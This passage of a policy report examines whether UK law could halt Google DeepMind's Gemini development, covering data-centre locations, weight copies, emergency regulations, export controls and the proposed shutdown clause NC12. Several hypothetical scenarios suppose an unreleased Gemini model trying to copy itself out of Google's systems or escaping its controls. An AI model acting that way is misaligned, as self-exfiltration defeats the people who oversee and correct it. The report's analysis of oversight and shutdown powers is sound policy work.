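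Google probably still trains its largest models mainly in the United States. The sites in the table are its largest known ones, and they form groups that suit synchronous training. Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are all in the Omaha area, with Lincoln about 80 kilometres away, and both Ohio sites are in the Columbus area. Google also chose American regions when it tested training across distant sites. There is perhaps a 95 percent chance that it did most of Gemini 4's training in the United States.

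No single site or state has most of the known capacity in the table. Ohio has 31 percent, Oklahoma 30, Nebraska 23 and Iowa 16. Closing Pryor would leave Google with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the other six sites. By comparison, SpaceX has 1.475 million at a single site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, according to Epoch AI, and closing it would severely harm the company.

A training run needs only part of this capacity. By published figures, a TPU v5p chip has a little under half the speed of an H100. Google disclosed only that it trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods. If it used ten, which is a guess, the run occupied about 42,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of the total in the table. Gemini 4 surely needed more, but if a halt left even one of these sites open, Google could still train a 2025-class model and possibly a better one.

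Current construction will add to the American share. Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids* projects 816,000 H100-equivalents at a new Iowa site by mid-2027. With planned additions at Columbus and Lincoln, the eight sites would reach about 3.7 million by the end of that year. These schedules often slip. A state that wanted to influence the result through electricity supply or permits would have more chances while the buildings are incomplete.

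### What Google has in Britain

Google's main known data centre in Britain is at Waltham Cross, just north of London. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, opened it on 16 September 2025. Google (2025) said in its announcement that the site would help meet demand for "AI-powered services like Google Cloud, Workspace, Search and Maps". It gave no power capacity or TPU count, and did not mention training Gemini there.

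The cost gives a rough idea of the scale. Google promised $1 billion for a 33-acre site in *Our $1 billion investment in a new UK data centre*. Epoch estimates that each of the seven American sites cost between $5.3 billion and $13.9 billion, including chips. Its rule of thumb is $12 billion per gigawatt for buildings and land, plus $26 billion for the computers. On that basis, $1 billion would buy about 26 megawatts with computers included, or 83 megawatts of buildings and land alone.

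If Google filled all of that space with Ironwood chips at the density Epoch estimates for Lincoln, Waltham Cross would hold between 37,000 and 117,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 to 5 percent of the total for the seven American sites. The real number is probably much lower, because Search, Maps and Workspace also need ordinary servers and storage. But Google may have spent more than the $1 billion it planned, or it may have AI chips in other British buildings, which an inspector could find out in a day by counting the chips.

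Google Cloud also has a London region, a group of data centres that customers can choose as a location. In early 2026, Google Cloud listed no TPUs for rent there. Google may still have had some in London for its own use, since the list only includes TPUs that customers can rent.

The Environment Agency's *Application for an environmental permit* (2023) links the Waltham Cross site to Global Infrastructure UK Limited, another Alphabet company. The form names Paul Manicle, presumably the same Dublin controller who sits on the board of DeepMind Holdings. An order that named only DeepMind Technologies would not apply to Global Infrastructure UK, even though one director may handle the paperwork for both.

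Even if Britain closed Waltham Cross, Google could probably keep training Gemini at close to full speed. British users might notice slower service, and customers who require their data to stay in the country would have a serious problem.

### Google's other foreign sites

Google rents out TPUs in Tokyo, Santiago, Eemshaven in the Netherlands and Changhua in Taiwan. The TPUs in Changhua are a very old version, but Eemshaven has the v5p, the chip Google used to train Gemini 2.5. Google Cloud's *Region dan zona TPU*, an Indonesian edition of its list of TPU locations from August 2025, also shows the v5p in three Belgian zones, each reserved for a single customer. In the most recent lists, the Ironwood TPU was available to rent only in Iowa.

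None of these lists gives the number of chips. A zone with a few hundred TPUs looks the same as one with fifty thousand, so we can't tell what share of Google's capacity is outside the United States. It is probably a small minority. But Google does not need much foreign capacity to continue some frontier work after an American shutdown, particularly if it can combine several small sites into one training run.

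### Serving happens in more places

Each copy of a finished model can work independently, so Google can put one in Tokyo and another in the Netherlands without a fast link between them. Placing copies in different countries gets answers to nearby users sooner and helps Google serve governments and companies that insist their data stay within a country's borders.

Britain is the best documented case. Telco Magazine's *Google Cloud Expands UK AI with Waltham Cross Centre* reported that customers could have Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models process their requests entirely within British data centres. Google must therefore have AI chips in Britain that can run Gemini, whether or not it rents them to anyone. The article also described services Google offers through local partners, such as the defence company Thales in France, and isolated installations for heavily regulated customers.

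The distinction between training sites and serving sites is becoming less useful. The later stages of training score a model's attempts at whole tasks. Most of the work in these stages is producing those attempts, which is the same work as serving. Google's engineers increased the computing for this stage for Gemini 2.5. Vahdat and Lohmeyer described the TPU 8i, one of the two newest chips, as designed for both serving and this kind of training. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the 8i and the 8t, the other new chip, which is meant for training, can each run various workloads.

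An order that closed Google's training clusters but not its serving sites would therefore leave Google with hardware for the later stages of training. To prevent this, a government would have to control what the chips were used for, which is much harder to check from outside than whether they are switched on.

### Where the weights are

Google does not publish where it keeps model weights, but the way it uses them reveals some of the locations. Every pod in a synchronous training run has a complete copy of the model split across its chips, as does every learner in Decoupled DiLoCo. If a run covers Iowa and Ohio, each state therefore has a complete copy. Google must also have made the training code and data available at both sites, so each state has everything needed to continue the run.

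Serving the models creates more copies of them, because any country where Google promises local processing for a model must have a copy of it. Britain therefore had a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. An isolated installation that includes Gemini would put a copy in a building that Google may not control.

If a British minister ordered Google to lock up every copy of Gemini in the country, the order might not cover any model close to the frontier. These copies are of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is more than a year old and one of Google's smaller models. Google trains its smaller models partly by having them imitate a larger one, but their weights do not contain the larger model's weights.

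Google probably keeps its newest models in the fewest places. It has no need to put an unreleased model near customers, and each extra site is another place from which somebody could steal it. Staff in Platform 37 can send requests to a model in Iowa and get answers in seconds without its weights entering Britain. The version of Gemini 4 used to work on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture may have existed only in the United States.

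The US government is therefore much better placed than Britain to find a copy of the latest weights within its territory. It could not be sure of finding every copy, because Google can send one abroad in minutes and satellite images cannot show where files are stored. To get a reliable list of copies, either government would have to ask Google and be able to punish a false answer.

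## What could British ministers order under existing law?

British ministers have no standing power to halt AI training, but they could probably stop most frontier work in London within a day or two. They would have to use powers that Parliament created to deal with floods, foreign takeovers, arms exports and telephone networks. The strongest of these lapses after a month unless ministers renew it, and none gives them clear authority over a training run in Iowa.

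Most of the powers belong to "the Secretary of State", a title that several senior ministers share and the law treats as a single office. An order would therefore normally be valid whichever department issued it. This matters because Prime Minister Andy Burnham restructured the departments responsible for AI in 2026, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

### Emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, before Parliament has voted on them. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice. If arranging that would cause serious delay, the prime minister or any Secretary of State can make them alone.

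The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in part of the UK, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes death, illness, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption to health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water and energy. An AI-assisted attack on banks or hospitals would clearly qualify. A training run might too, even one outside the UK, because the definition covers situations that "may cause" loss of life. But the emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, so a general fear that AI will become uncontrollable within five years would probably not be enough.

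Ministers must also be satisfied that the regulations are urgent and necessary. They can use emergency regulations even when an ordinary law could do the same job, if that law might be too slow or too weak. Each measure must be proportionate to the emergency and compatible with human rights law. Ready Scotland's *Emergency powers*, official guidance for emergency planners, describes the regulations as a last resort.

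Regulations that pass these tests can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could do. They can ban specified activities, close places, override other statutes, and confiscate or destroy property with or without compensation. They cannot conscript people, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act. The Civil Contingencies Act lists purposes such as protecting life and restoring communications. It does not list AI, but the list is not exhaustive, according to the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes*.

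Regulations made under these powers expire no later than 30 days after ministers make them. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days after that unless both Houses approve them. Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones expire, so a year-long halt would take 13 sets of regulations and 13 rounds of votes.

No government seems to have used Part 2. Angela Eagle, the security minister, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that she did not think anyone had used the powers "in this form" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of civil contingencies at the Cabinet Office, agreed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers locked the country down under public health law instead.

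Hargreaves also described a gap where a company makes decisions that are rational for itself but could lead to an emergency. Officials were considering whether the government needs to be able to step in, and are due to publish a review of the Act in 2027. The people who know this law best evidently don't see it as an obvious tool against a company that is behaving lawfully.

### A ban on frontier work, step by step

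Suppose government testers discover that an unreleased Gemini model can disable hospital networks and has tried to copy itself out of Google's systems. Ministers make a regulation the same day. It forbids anyone in the UK to carry out or assist a training run above a set amount of computation. It also forbids anyone to connect from British premises to a computer anywhere in the world for that purpose, or to use an unreleased frontier model for AI research. Google must preserve its access logs and show them to an inspector.

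Because the regulation applies to "anyone", ministers wouldn't need to know which Alphabet company employs the staff. It would bind both DeepMind Technologies and Google's main British company, as well as each engineer personally. Ministers would have to take more care over geography, because emergency regulations must specify which parts of the UK or English regions they cover. A regulation for London alone would miss the data centre at Waltham Cross, just over the boundary in Hertfordshire, and engineers who work from home in Cambridge or Kent.

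The ban on remote connections would have the most effect, because frontier training runs mainly take place in the United States and a ban on training in Britain would stop very little by itself. Under the connection ban, an engineer in King's Cross who adjusted a run in Iowa would commit an offence in Britain, though the run would continue under colleagues in California.

Ministers could arguably go further and order someone in London with the right permissions to end the American run, because the Act allows regulations that give directions and require people to act. But Google could withdraw that person's permissions within minutes and restart the run from a saved copy. The person might also break American law by shutting down the computers against the owner's wishes. A British court would probably hesitate to uphold such an order.

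A regulation aimed directly at Google's staff in Iowa would be weaker still. Parliament can make laws about conduct abroad, and emergency regulations can contain anything an Act of Parliament could. However, the duty to specify parts of the UK suggests that Parliament meant the regulations to apply at home. Beyond the coast, the Act mentions only the territorial sea, fishing waters and the continental shelf.

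If ministers put the regulation before Parliament on Tuesday, both Houses would have to approve it by the end of the following Monday. Google could meanwhile ask the High Court to suspend or quash it. Its best argument would be that the ban was disproportionate, because it would do serious harm to Britain while the dangerous model kept running in Ohio. Ministers could reply that losing a quarter to a third of the division's human work would slow the next model and give others time to respond.

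Courts usually give ministers wide discretion on national security, so the first set of regulations would probably survive a legal challenge. Later sets would be harder to defend because, as Google moved the London projects to California, each renewal would reduce the danger less while doing Britain just as much harm.

Ministers have no standing power to shut down a data centre, but they could create one overnight through emergency regulations and order Waltham Cross to close. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records the Labour MP Alex Sobel telling colleagues that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre". James Frith, the Cabinet Office minister who replied, talked about Britain's access to AI and did not mention Part 2. He was hurrying through prepared remarks, so the omission is only weak evidence that the government had no plan.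 Ministers did reject a dedicated "kill switch" in September, according to Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026).

### Undoing the 2014 purchase

Google bought DeepMind when ministers had little power to prevent it. The Enterprise Act 2002 let them intervene in a merger on national security grounds, but usually only if the target had more than £70 million of British turnover or the two companies together would supply at least a quarter of some market. DeepMind was a research start-up with almost nothing to sell, so the deal almost certainly met neither condition. Ministers did not cut the turnover threshold for AI companies to £1 million until 2020.

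There is no public sign that anyone in government reviewed the sale. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) found a mention of it in a general House of Lords debate on research investment, several months after the deal closed.

Ministers would use the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, which lets them review a deal that gives somebody control of a company or an asset. According to the government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions* (2023), ministers can clear a deal, attach conditions to it, block it or unwind it. In November 2022, for example, they ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of a Welsh factory that it had taken over in July 2021.

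The Act covers only trigger events since 12 November 2020, so ministers cannot use it against Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind or the November 2019 reorganisation that put DeepMind Technologies under its English parent. Ministers generally have six months to act after they learn of a deal, and no more than five years after it happened.

A new reorganisation could fall within the Act. A person gains control of a company when their shareholding passes 25 or 50 percent, or reaches 75 percent. Deals within one corporate group also count, as the law firm Bird & Bird (2022) and Elemental CoSec's *The National Security and Investment Act* (2022) both warned. AI is one of 17 sensitive sectors in which the buyer must notify the government beforehand (Stevens & Bolton, *National Security and Investment Act 2021*). If Google moved the single share in DeepMind Technologies to an American company, it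 would probably need approval first, and the transfer would be void without it.

Google has no reason to move the share, however. To keep a project going after a British halt, it would move the research.

### Could ministers freeze a transfer of research or weights?

Ministers can also review deals for assets, including source code, algorithms and trade secrets, though buyers do not have to report these deals in advance. They used this power in July 2022 to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The power also covers assets held abroad that are used in connection with activities in Britain or to supply goods or services to people there.

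An existing British power could most clearly reach engineers in Mountain View if a London team invented a new training method and DeepMind Technologies signed the rights over to Google LLC in California. Ministers could call in the transfer and issue an interim order forbidding Google LLC to use the method during the review. The review lasts 30 working days and can be extended by another 45, for a total of about 15 weeks. A final order can last indefinitely. It can also govern what a company does abroad if the company does business in Britain, as Google LLC probably does.

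It would cover very little of their work, though. A person gains control of an asset only by acquiring a right or interest that allows them to use it, or to use it more than before. DeepMind Technologies already passes control of its services to its Alphabet customers as it performs them. If those contracts give Google LLC the right to every result as soon as it exists, sending a copy to California later gives Google LLC no new right to use it. Ministers' ability to act would therefore depend on private agreements within the group.

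Ministers would also have to show that the transfer itself created a risk to national security. That was plausible when a Chinese company wanted British technology, but it is harder to show when an American company receives research it commissioned from a subsidiary it has owned since 2014. Their strongest argument would be that the transfer was a way round a British halt. They could then freeze the transferred method, but not the rest of Gemini.

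Model weights would be an even less promising target. They can stay in America while London staff use them remotely, so there would usually be no transfer out of Britain to stop. Appointing Kavukcuoglu to run the division from California was not a trigger event either, because nobody acquired a company or an asset through it.

### Export controls on technical knowledge

Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers can require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology out of Britain. An email or a shared file can count as an export. An engineer in London who gives new training code to colleagues in California is transferring it abroad.

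The current export control lists focus on military equipment and on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. They include some advanced chips, encryption and quantum computers, but have no general entry for the weights or training code of a large AI model. Exporters also need a licence for unlisted items if they know the buyer may use them for weapons of mass destruction. These rules don't cover ordinary cooperation on Gemini. Even if they did, a general licence already allows companies to send most listed dual-use items to the United States.

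Ministers could change this without a new Act. In April 2024 they added entries on quantum computing and semiconductor technology by regulation, and they could add frontier training code the same way and exclude it from the general licence. They would have to tie the control to a danger the Act recognises, such as harm to national security, and could restrict ordinary scientific communication only as far as necessary.

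A rule requiring export licences for AI model technology might also disrupt development in London, because teams there and in California work on the same models. British engineers would need permission to share almost any useful change. If ministers refused the licences, Google would have to remove its London teams from Gemini or stop them from writing new code for it. Unlike an emergency regulation, the rule would not expire after a month.

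An export control would not forbid work that stayed in Britain, and it could not bring back anything already in California. Google also has nearly all the chips in the United States and could continue with the code it already had. An export control may be the best existing tool for a government that wants to stop London from contributing to Gemini, but it would not allow Britain to stop Gemini itself.

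### Cutting the connection to the data centres

London's dependence on distant computers suggests another approach, which is to interfere with the network. Two laws come close to allowing this.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's main surveillance law, lets a Secretary of State order a telecommunications operator in the UK to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary for national security, if they are proportionate and a senior judge approves. The order, called a national security notice, has no fixed expiry date, and the operator may not reveal it without permission. The Act's definition of an operator includes companies that control part of a communications system in Britain, so it probably covers at least one Google company.

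Read literally, this would allow a minister to order Google to disconnect Platform 37 from its training clusters. But the Act's examples involve helping the intelligence services and dealing with emergencies, and a court would probably doubt that Parliament intended a surveillance law to include a power to close research laboratories. The order would also be hard to keep secret, because more than a thousand people would be unable to work as soon as it took effect.

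Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister make Ofcom, the communications regulator, suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or communications service. The minister must reasonably believe that this is necessary for public safety, public health or national security. The Act sets no 30-day limit.

The section covers services that carry signals. People reach a chatbot over such a service, but the chatbot is not one itself, and neither is training a model. Ministers could perhaps suspend a private network that Google runs between London and America, but staff could then connect through any ordinary internet provider. Suspending enough providers to prevent that would also cut off the providers' other customers. A remote access ban under emergency regulations would be broader and more precise, because it would forbid the activity without shutting down networks.

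### What the regulators could do

Data protection law is the only one of these laws that a British authority has used in a case involving DeepMind's work. From 2015, the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to develop and test Streams, an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the law because it had not properly informed patients, who would not have expected anyone to use their records this way.

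The case does not suggest that the regulator could stop frontier work. The Commissioner ruled against the hospital trust because it was legally responsible for the records and DeepMind processed them on its behalf. She did not fine anyone or close the project. The trust promised to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit, and its doctors went on using Streams. The ruling also came more than a year after journalists revealed the scale of the arrangement.

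The regulator now has stronger powers. It can order a company to stop processing personal data, within 24 hours in urgent cases, and can fine it up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be $14 billion based on Alphabet's 2024 revenue. But the order would have to be about personal data. Google could respond by removing or replacing the data, or by arguing that British law does not apply to a particular American training run. Ministers who are worried about a model also cannot tell the regulator to find a breach.

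Competition law has the same problem. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google a special status in search, which lets the CMA impose rules on how Google treats users and rivals. The status covered AI-generated answers in search but not, initially, the Gemini assistant. A competition regulator can require fair treatment of publishers or rival search engines, but it has no authority to halt research on the grounds that the result might be dangerous.

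### What Britain could enforce in London

An order's force depends on the penalty for ignoring it, so the table shows the maximum penalties in England and Wales under the main laws.

| Law | Longest prison sentence | Largest fine on a company |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency regulations | 3 months | No limit |
| National Security and Investment Act | 5 years | £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
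| Export controls | 10 years | No limit |
| National security notice | None, but up to 2 years for defying a court order to comply | No limit for defying a court order |
| Communications Act, section 132 | None | No limit |
| Data protection order | None | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The emergency power would let ministers do the most, but breaking a regulation made under it carries the shortest prison sentence, three months. That would probably still deter a London engineer, because few people would risk prison, a criminal record and trouble with future visas to keep a training run on schedule. Google's lawyers would almost certainly tell British staff to stop while the company challenged the regulation in court.

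Some cheating would be hard to detect. Police can see who enters Platform 37, but they cannot tell from outside whether somebody at home in Hackney is connected to a cluster in Ohio. Google's access logs would show the connection, and a colleague who disapproved might report it. Inspectors could take laptops and demand records, although a company determined to deceive them could keep some logs in California.

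Britain would mostly be unable to extradite the people who run DeepMind. DeepMind Technologies' two directors live in the United States and Ireland, and Pichai and Kavukcuoglu work in California. Britain's extradition arrangements with both countries generally require an offence that carries at least a year in prison, which rules out breaches of emergency regulations. Offences under the other laws carry longer sentences and would meet that condition, but an American court would also consider whether the same conduct was a crime in the United States, and training an AI model is not.

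The National Security and Investment Act allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's turnover, including the turnover of businesses it owns but not that of its parent. Based on 2024 figures, 5 percent is about £66 million for DeepMind Technologies and $17.5 billion for Alphabet. Ministers would therefore need a breach by Alphabet itself, or by Google LLC, to threaten a fine large enough to worry Pichai.

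Britain would struggle to collect a fine of that size without help from American courts, which do not usually enforce another country's penalties. It could instead target Alphabet's British property, and the most valuable known buildings are Platform 37 and Waltham Cross. Emergency regulations could allow ministers to seize them, though human rights law normally requires compensation when a state takes property. Losing both would be expensive and embarrassing for Google but would remove little of the computing behind Gemini.

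The Home Office could also put pressure on staff by withdrawing the permission Google needs to sponsor skilled foreign workers, who are common in AI research. That could force many of them to leave the country within months. But this power exists to control immigration, and a court would probably stop a minister who used it to slow down AI. Withdrawing permission would also send researchers to the places where Google wanted to move the work.

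Britain's enforcement powers are therefore strongest against people who live in London and have the least say over Gemini. Britain could use them to enforce a halt in London, but not to make Google's executives extend it to the rest of the division.

### Could ministers buy or nationalise the company?

In *AI Nationalism* (2018), Ian Hogarth asked whether Britain should have blocked DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google, and whether it should buy the company and make it independent again. Hogarth, a British investor who later became the first chair of the government's AI Security Institute, listed nationalisation as the least common of nine ways governments had tried to advance their interests in AI.

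Hogarth's argument was mainly about national power and prosperity. He thought countries would soon compete over AI as they had over oil and nuclear weapons, and that Britain had lost its best candidate for a national champion. In the longer term, he wanted DeepMind to become an international non-profit organisation. He also acknowledged the argument for the sale, since an independent DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018, which would have been very difficult for a company without revenue.

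Hogarth guessed that DeepMind's price could be anywhere from $5 billion to $50 billion, and suspected that Google would refuse almost any offer from a rival. Ministers could make an offer, but Alphabet has even less reason to accept one in 2026, now that so many of its products depend on Gemini.

Ministers have no general power to nationalise a company against its owner's wishes. They took over the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008 under an Act that Parliament had passed for the purpose. In April 2025 Parliament passed another in a single day, allowing ministers to direct the running of British Steel's Scunthorpe works. Britain can therefore legislate quickly to save a business. Taking control of DeepMind Technologies would need another Act, unless ministers tried to seize its share under emergency regulations.

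Emergency regulations can confiscate property, including shares, and the Act preserves anything done before the regulations lapse. A share transfer completed within the 30 days could therefore, in principle, outlast the emergency. But a permanent seizure would be very hard to justify as a proportionate response to a temporary danger, particularly without fair compensation.

Even if the seizure succeeded, Google could leave the government with a company that had no staff and no customers. In 2018, Hogarth could reasonably describe DeepMind as a laboratory that Britain might buy back. By the end of 2024, the English company was little more than a set of research contracts with the rest of Alphabet, and Google could end those contracts.

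To acquire a working laboratory, the government would also have to take over the business that employs the London staff, obtain rights to the code and find new computers. Employees could refuse to transfer, and many would have offers from California. At 2024 levels, staff and related costs would be about £1 billion a year, excluding the computers.

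## What new powers has Britain considered, and would they reach Gemini?

The main proposal before Parliament is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let ministers give orders to companies that run important computer systems. Ministers could probably use it to order Google to switch off its AI chips in Britain. It would be much less useful against a model still in training in Iowa, because its purpose is to protect networks from attack.

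The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, and the Lords began examining it in detail on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It had not become law by 30 November, so ministers could not yet use any of its powers.

### Which parts of Google the Bill covers

The Bill would extend the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 to data centres, with Ofcom as their regulator. The Regulations require suppliers of services such as water, energy and health care to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), a minister distinguishes "third party" data centres, which serve other organisations, from "enterprise" ones, which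 serve only their owner. The Bill would cover third-party centres with at least one megawatt of computing equipment and enterprise centres with at least ten.

Google's site at Waltham Cross almost certainly qualifies. Google has not published the site's capacity, but its cost suggests tens of megawatts, which would exceed either threshold. The duties would fall on whichever Alphabet company operates the site.

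The 2018 regulations already cover search engines and cloud computing, so Google is probably subject to them for those services. Platform 37 is an office, so it would not count as a data centre. The Bill as introduced would probably not cover DeepMind Technologies, because it only sells research to other Alphabet companies.

### What ministers could order

Part 4 of the Bill would let ministers give particular companies binding instructions, called national security directions. The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities* (2026) explains that ministers could use the main power, in clause 43, only if they consider that a compromise of an important computer system, or the threat of one, "gives rise to a risk to national security". The direction must also be "necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security". The government's example is an order to a company to search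 its network for a hostile state's hackers.

In late August, the government proposed major changes, listed in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*. One would extend clause 43 to companies outside the 2018 regulations if they carry on an essential activity in Britain or supply something that such an activity needs. An activity would be essential if the minister considered it essential to the economy or daily life.

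Another change would create "vendor-related directions", which Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, described as a potential ban on buying from risky vendors. A minister could give one if "a risk to national security arises or could arise" from a company's use of somebody else's products in its essential systems. Again, the direction would have to be necessary and proportionate. It could require the company to:

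- manage its systems in a particular way
- reduce risks to essential services, or limit the damage from them
- provide information
- stop or restrict its use of "goods, services or facilities"
- refrain from installing goods or taking up services
- remove, disable or modify goods or facilities, or modify services
- appoint a cybersecurity expert
- do something, or refrain from doing it, in Britain or "a place other than the United Kingdom"

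Clause 43 has a similar list. Neither list mentions shutting down a data centre, but an order to disable equipment or stop using a facility could have the same effect. So a minister could probably order Google to turn off its TPUs at Waltham Cross if the situation met the legal test.

The main difficulty is that clause 43, even with the government's changes, requires an actual or threatened compromise of the recipient's own systems. If a Gemini model escaped its controls and copied itself across Google's British servers, that would clearly count. But if testers found that an unreleased model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, nobody would have compromised Google's systems. A minister would then struggle to use the clause, even though the danger might be far greater.

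The last item on the list might let a minister issue an order about a data centre in Iowa. Google's British services may rely on machines abroad, and the Bill also covers systems "associated" with those an essential service uses. Government lawyers could argue that a training cluster on the same network is an associated system. But a court would probably want a much closer link to Britain before it let a minister close an American data centre, and Google could point out that nothing in Britain depends on a model it has not released.

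Vendor-related directions would bind Google's customers. A minister could order British banks, hospitals and power companies to stop using Gemini, even if Google ran it entirely from the United States. Such an order would cost Google some sales but would not interrupt a training run.

Ministers could at least use the proposed powers quickly. In an urgent case, they could bring a new company within Part 4 by regulations and give it a direction the same day. The regulations would lapse after 28 days, not counting parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved them, but anything ministers had already done under them would remain valid. Ministers could also skip consultation or keep a direction secret on national security grounds. Emergency regulations can forbid a much wider range of activities, but they expire after 30 days, whereas the proposed vendor clauses set no expiry date for a direction.

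A company that disobeyed a direction could face a penalty of up to £17 million or 10 percent of its turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 10 percent of 2024 revenue would be $35 billion. But the UK government intends to count only the turnover of the company that received the direction, unless particular factors justify including the rest of the group. The penalty for a continuing breach could reach £100,000 a day, or £36.5 million a year, which is a little over an hour of Alphabet's 2024 revenue.

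### Sobel's shutdown clause

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who had told colleagues that Britain had no red button for data centres, tried to add one to the Bill through new clause 12 (NC12). Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored it, and Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed it, as Computer Weekly reported.

Sobel's clause, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving themselves the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems that those data centres "used or deployed". Even if Parliament had approved the clause, ministers would not have had this power until they made the regulations.

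A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of an important computer system, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, to order a shutdown. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

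NC12 would also have required data centre operators to prepare for a shutdown by installing the necessary equipment, maintaining a secure line to the minister and holding regular exercises. After a shutdown, they could have reopened only once they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Ignoring these requirements would have been a crime, and officials could themselves have closed the premises or turned off the systems.

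Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials had closed an operator's premises, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the enforcement measures or award compensation. Challenging the shutdown order itself would have required an ordinary judicial review. In either case, the court would probably have heard the challenge after the machines had been switched off.

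### Would NC12 have covered Gemini?

If criminals had used a released version of Gemini to break into hospital networks across Britain, NC12 would probably have applied. Ministers could have ordered Google to stop running the model at Waltham Cross, but users could still have reached copies in the Netherlands or Iowa. The clause arguably covered those copies too, because it defined "used or deployed" by whether people or essential services in Britain could use the system, regardless of where it ran. But British officials could not have shut down the copies in Iowa themselves.

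Suppose an unreleased Gemini model, still in training in Iowa, had tried to escape Google's control. Nobody outside Google could have used it, so Google could have argued that no data centre had "used or deployed" it. Government lawyers might have replied that London staff with internal access were "a substantial number of individuals within the United Kingdom". They would still have had to show that an important system was already compromised, because NC12, unlike clause 43, did not cover a threat alone.

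In the emergencies debate that Parallel Parliament recorded on 2 June, Sobel had described a broader power than his clause contained. He said it would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres and let the government act on sufficient evidence that things "will go wrong". The clause did require data centres used for training to prepare for a shutdown. But it mentioned superintelligent AI only as a subject for ministers' six-monthly reports, and a dangerous training run alone would not have triggered the shutdown power, even in Britain.

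### How Parliament dealt with it

MPs debated NC12 on 16 June 2026 alongside more than a dozen other proposals, which Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments that went to a vote. They concerned reliance on foreign technology, a register of hostile states and the sharing of information with foreign authorities, and the government defeated each by at least 84 votes. MPs did not vote on NC12, so it was not added to the Bill and there is no recorded count of its supporters.

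Peers took up the idea in September, calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, sought standards, inspection and enforcement powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Baroness Kidron proposed letting Ofcom regulate a data centre of any size if an incident there could cause serious national disruption, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Her change would have made little difference to Waltham Cross, which is probably large enough to be covered without it.

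Ministers rejected the kill switch that month. Judging by their own amendments, they may have thought a separate shutdown power unnecessary for attacks on essential services, because Part 4 would already let them order a company to disable equipment. They also seem to have preferred a law organised around those services to one that regulated AI developers directly.

However, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* on 4 September that ministers were exploring further powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Such a restriction could keep a dangerous model away from British users, but Google could still train it and use it internally.

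### The lapsed plan for compulsory testing

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that Keir Starmer's government had audited its powers over AI and planned compulsory testing before release, but that the plan had lapsed.

By then Andy Burnham was prime minister and had abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) described pressure on the new government to explain its strategy and funding. The Cabinet Office took on much of the AI policy work. Its senior minister, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, is not a Secretary of State, which is presumably why a government amendment would also let the Chancellor use the Part 4 powers.

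Kanishka Narayan, the minister for artificial intelligence, promised on 12 October to "use every power at our disposal" and "legislate wherever necessary". His speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), compared the present to the Industrial Revolution, when early laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833. The comparison is apt, except that the inspectors had a legal right to enter mills and Britain's AI testers have no equivalent right to enter laboratories.

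### What the AI Security Institute can test

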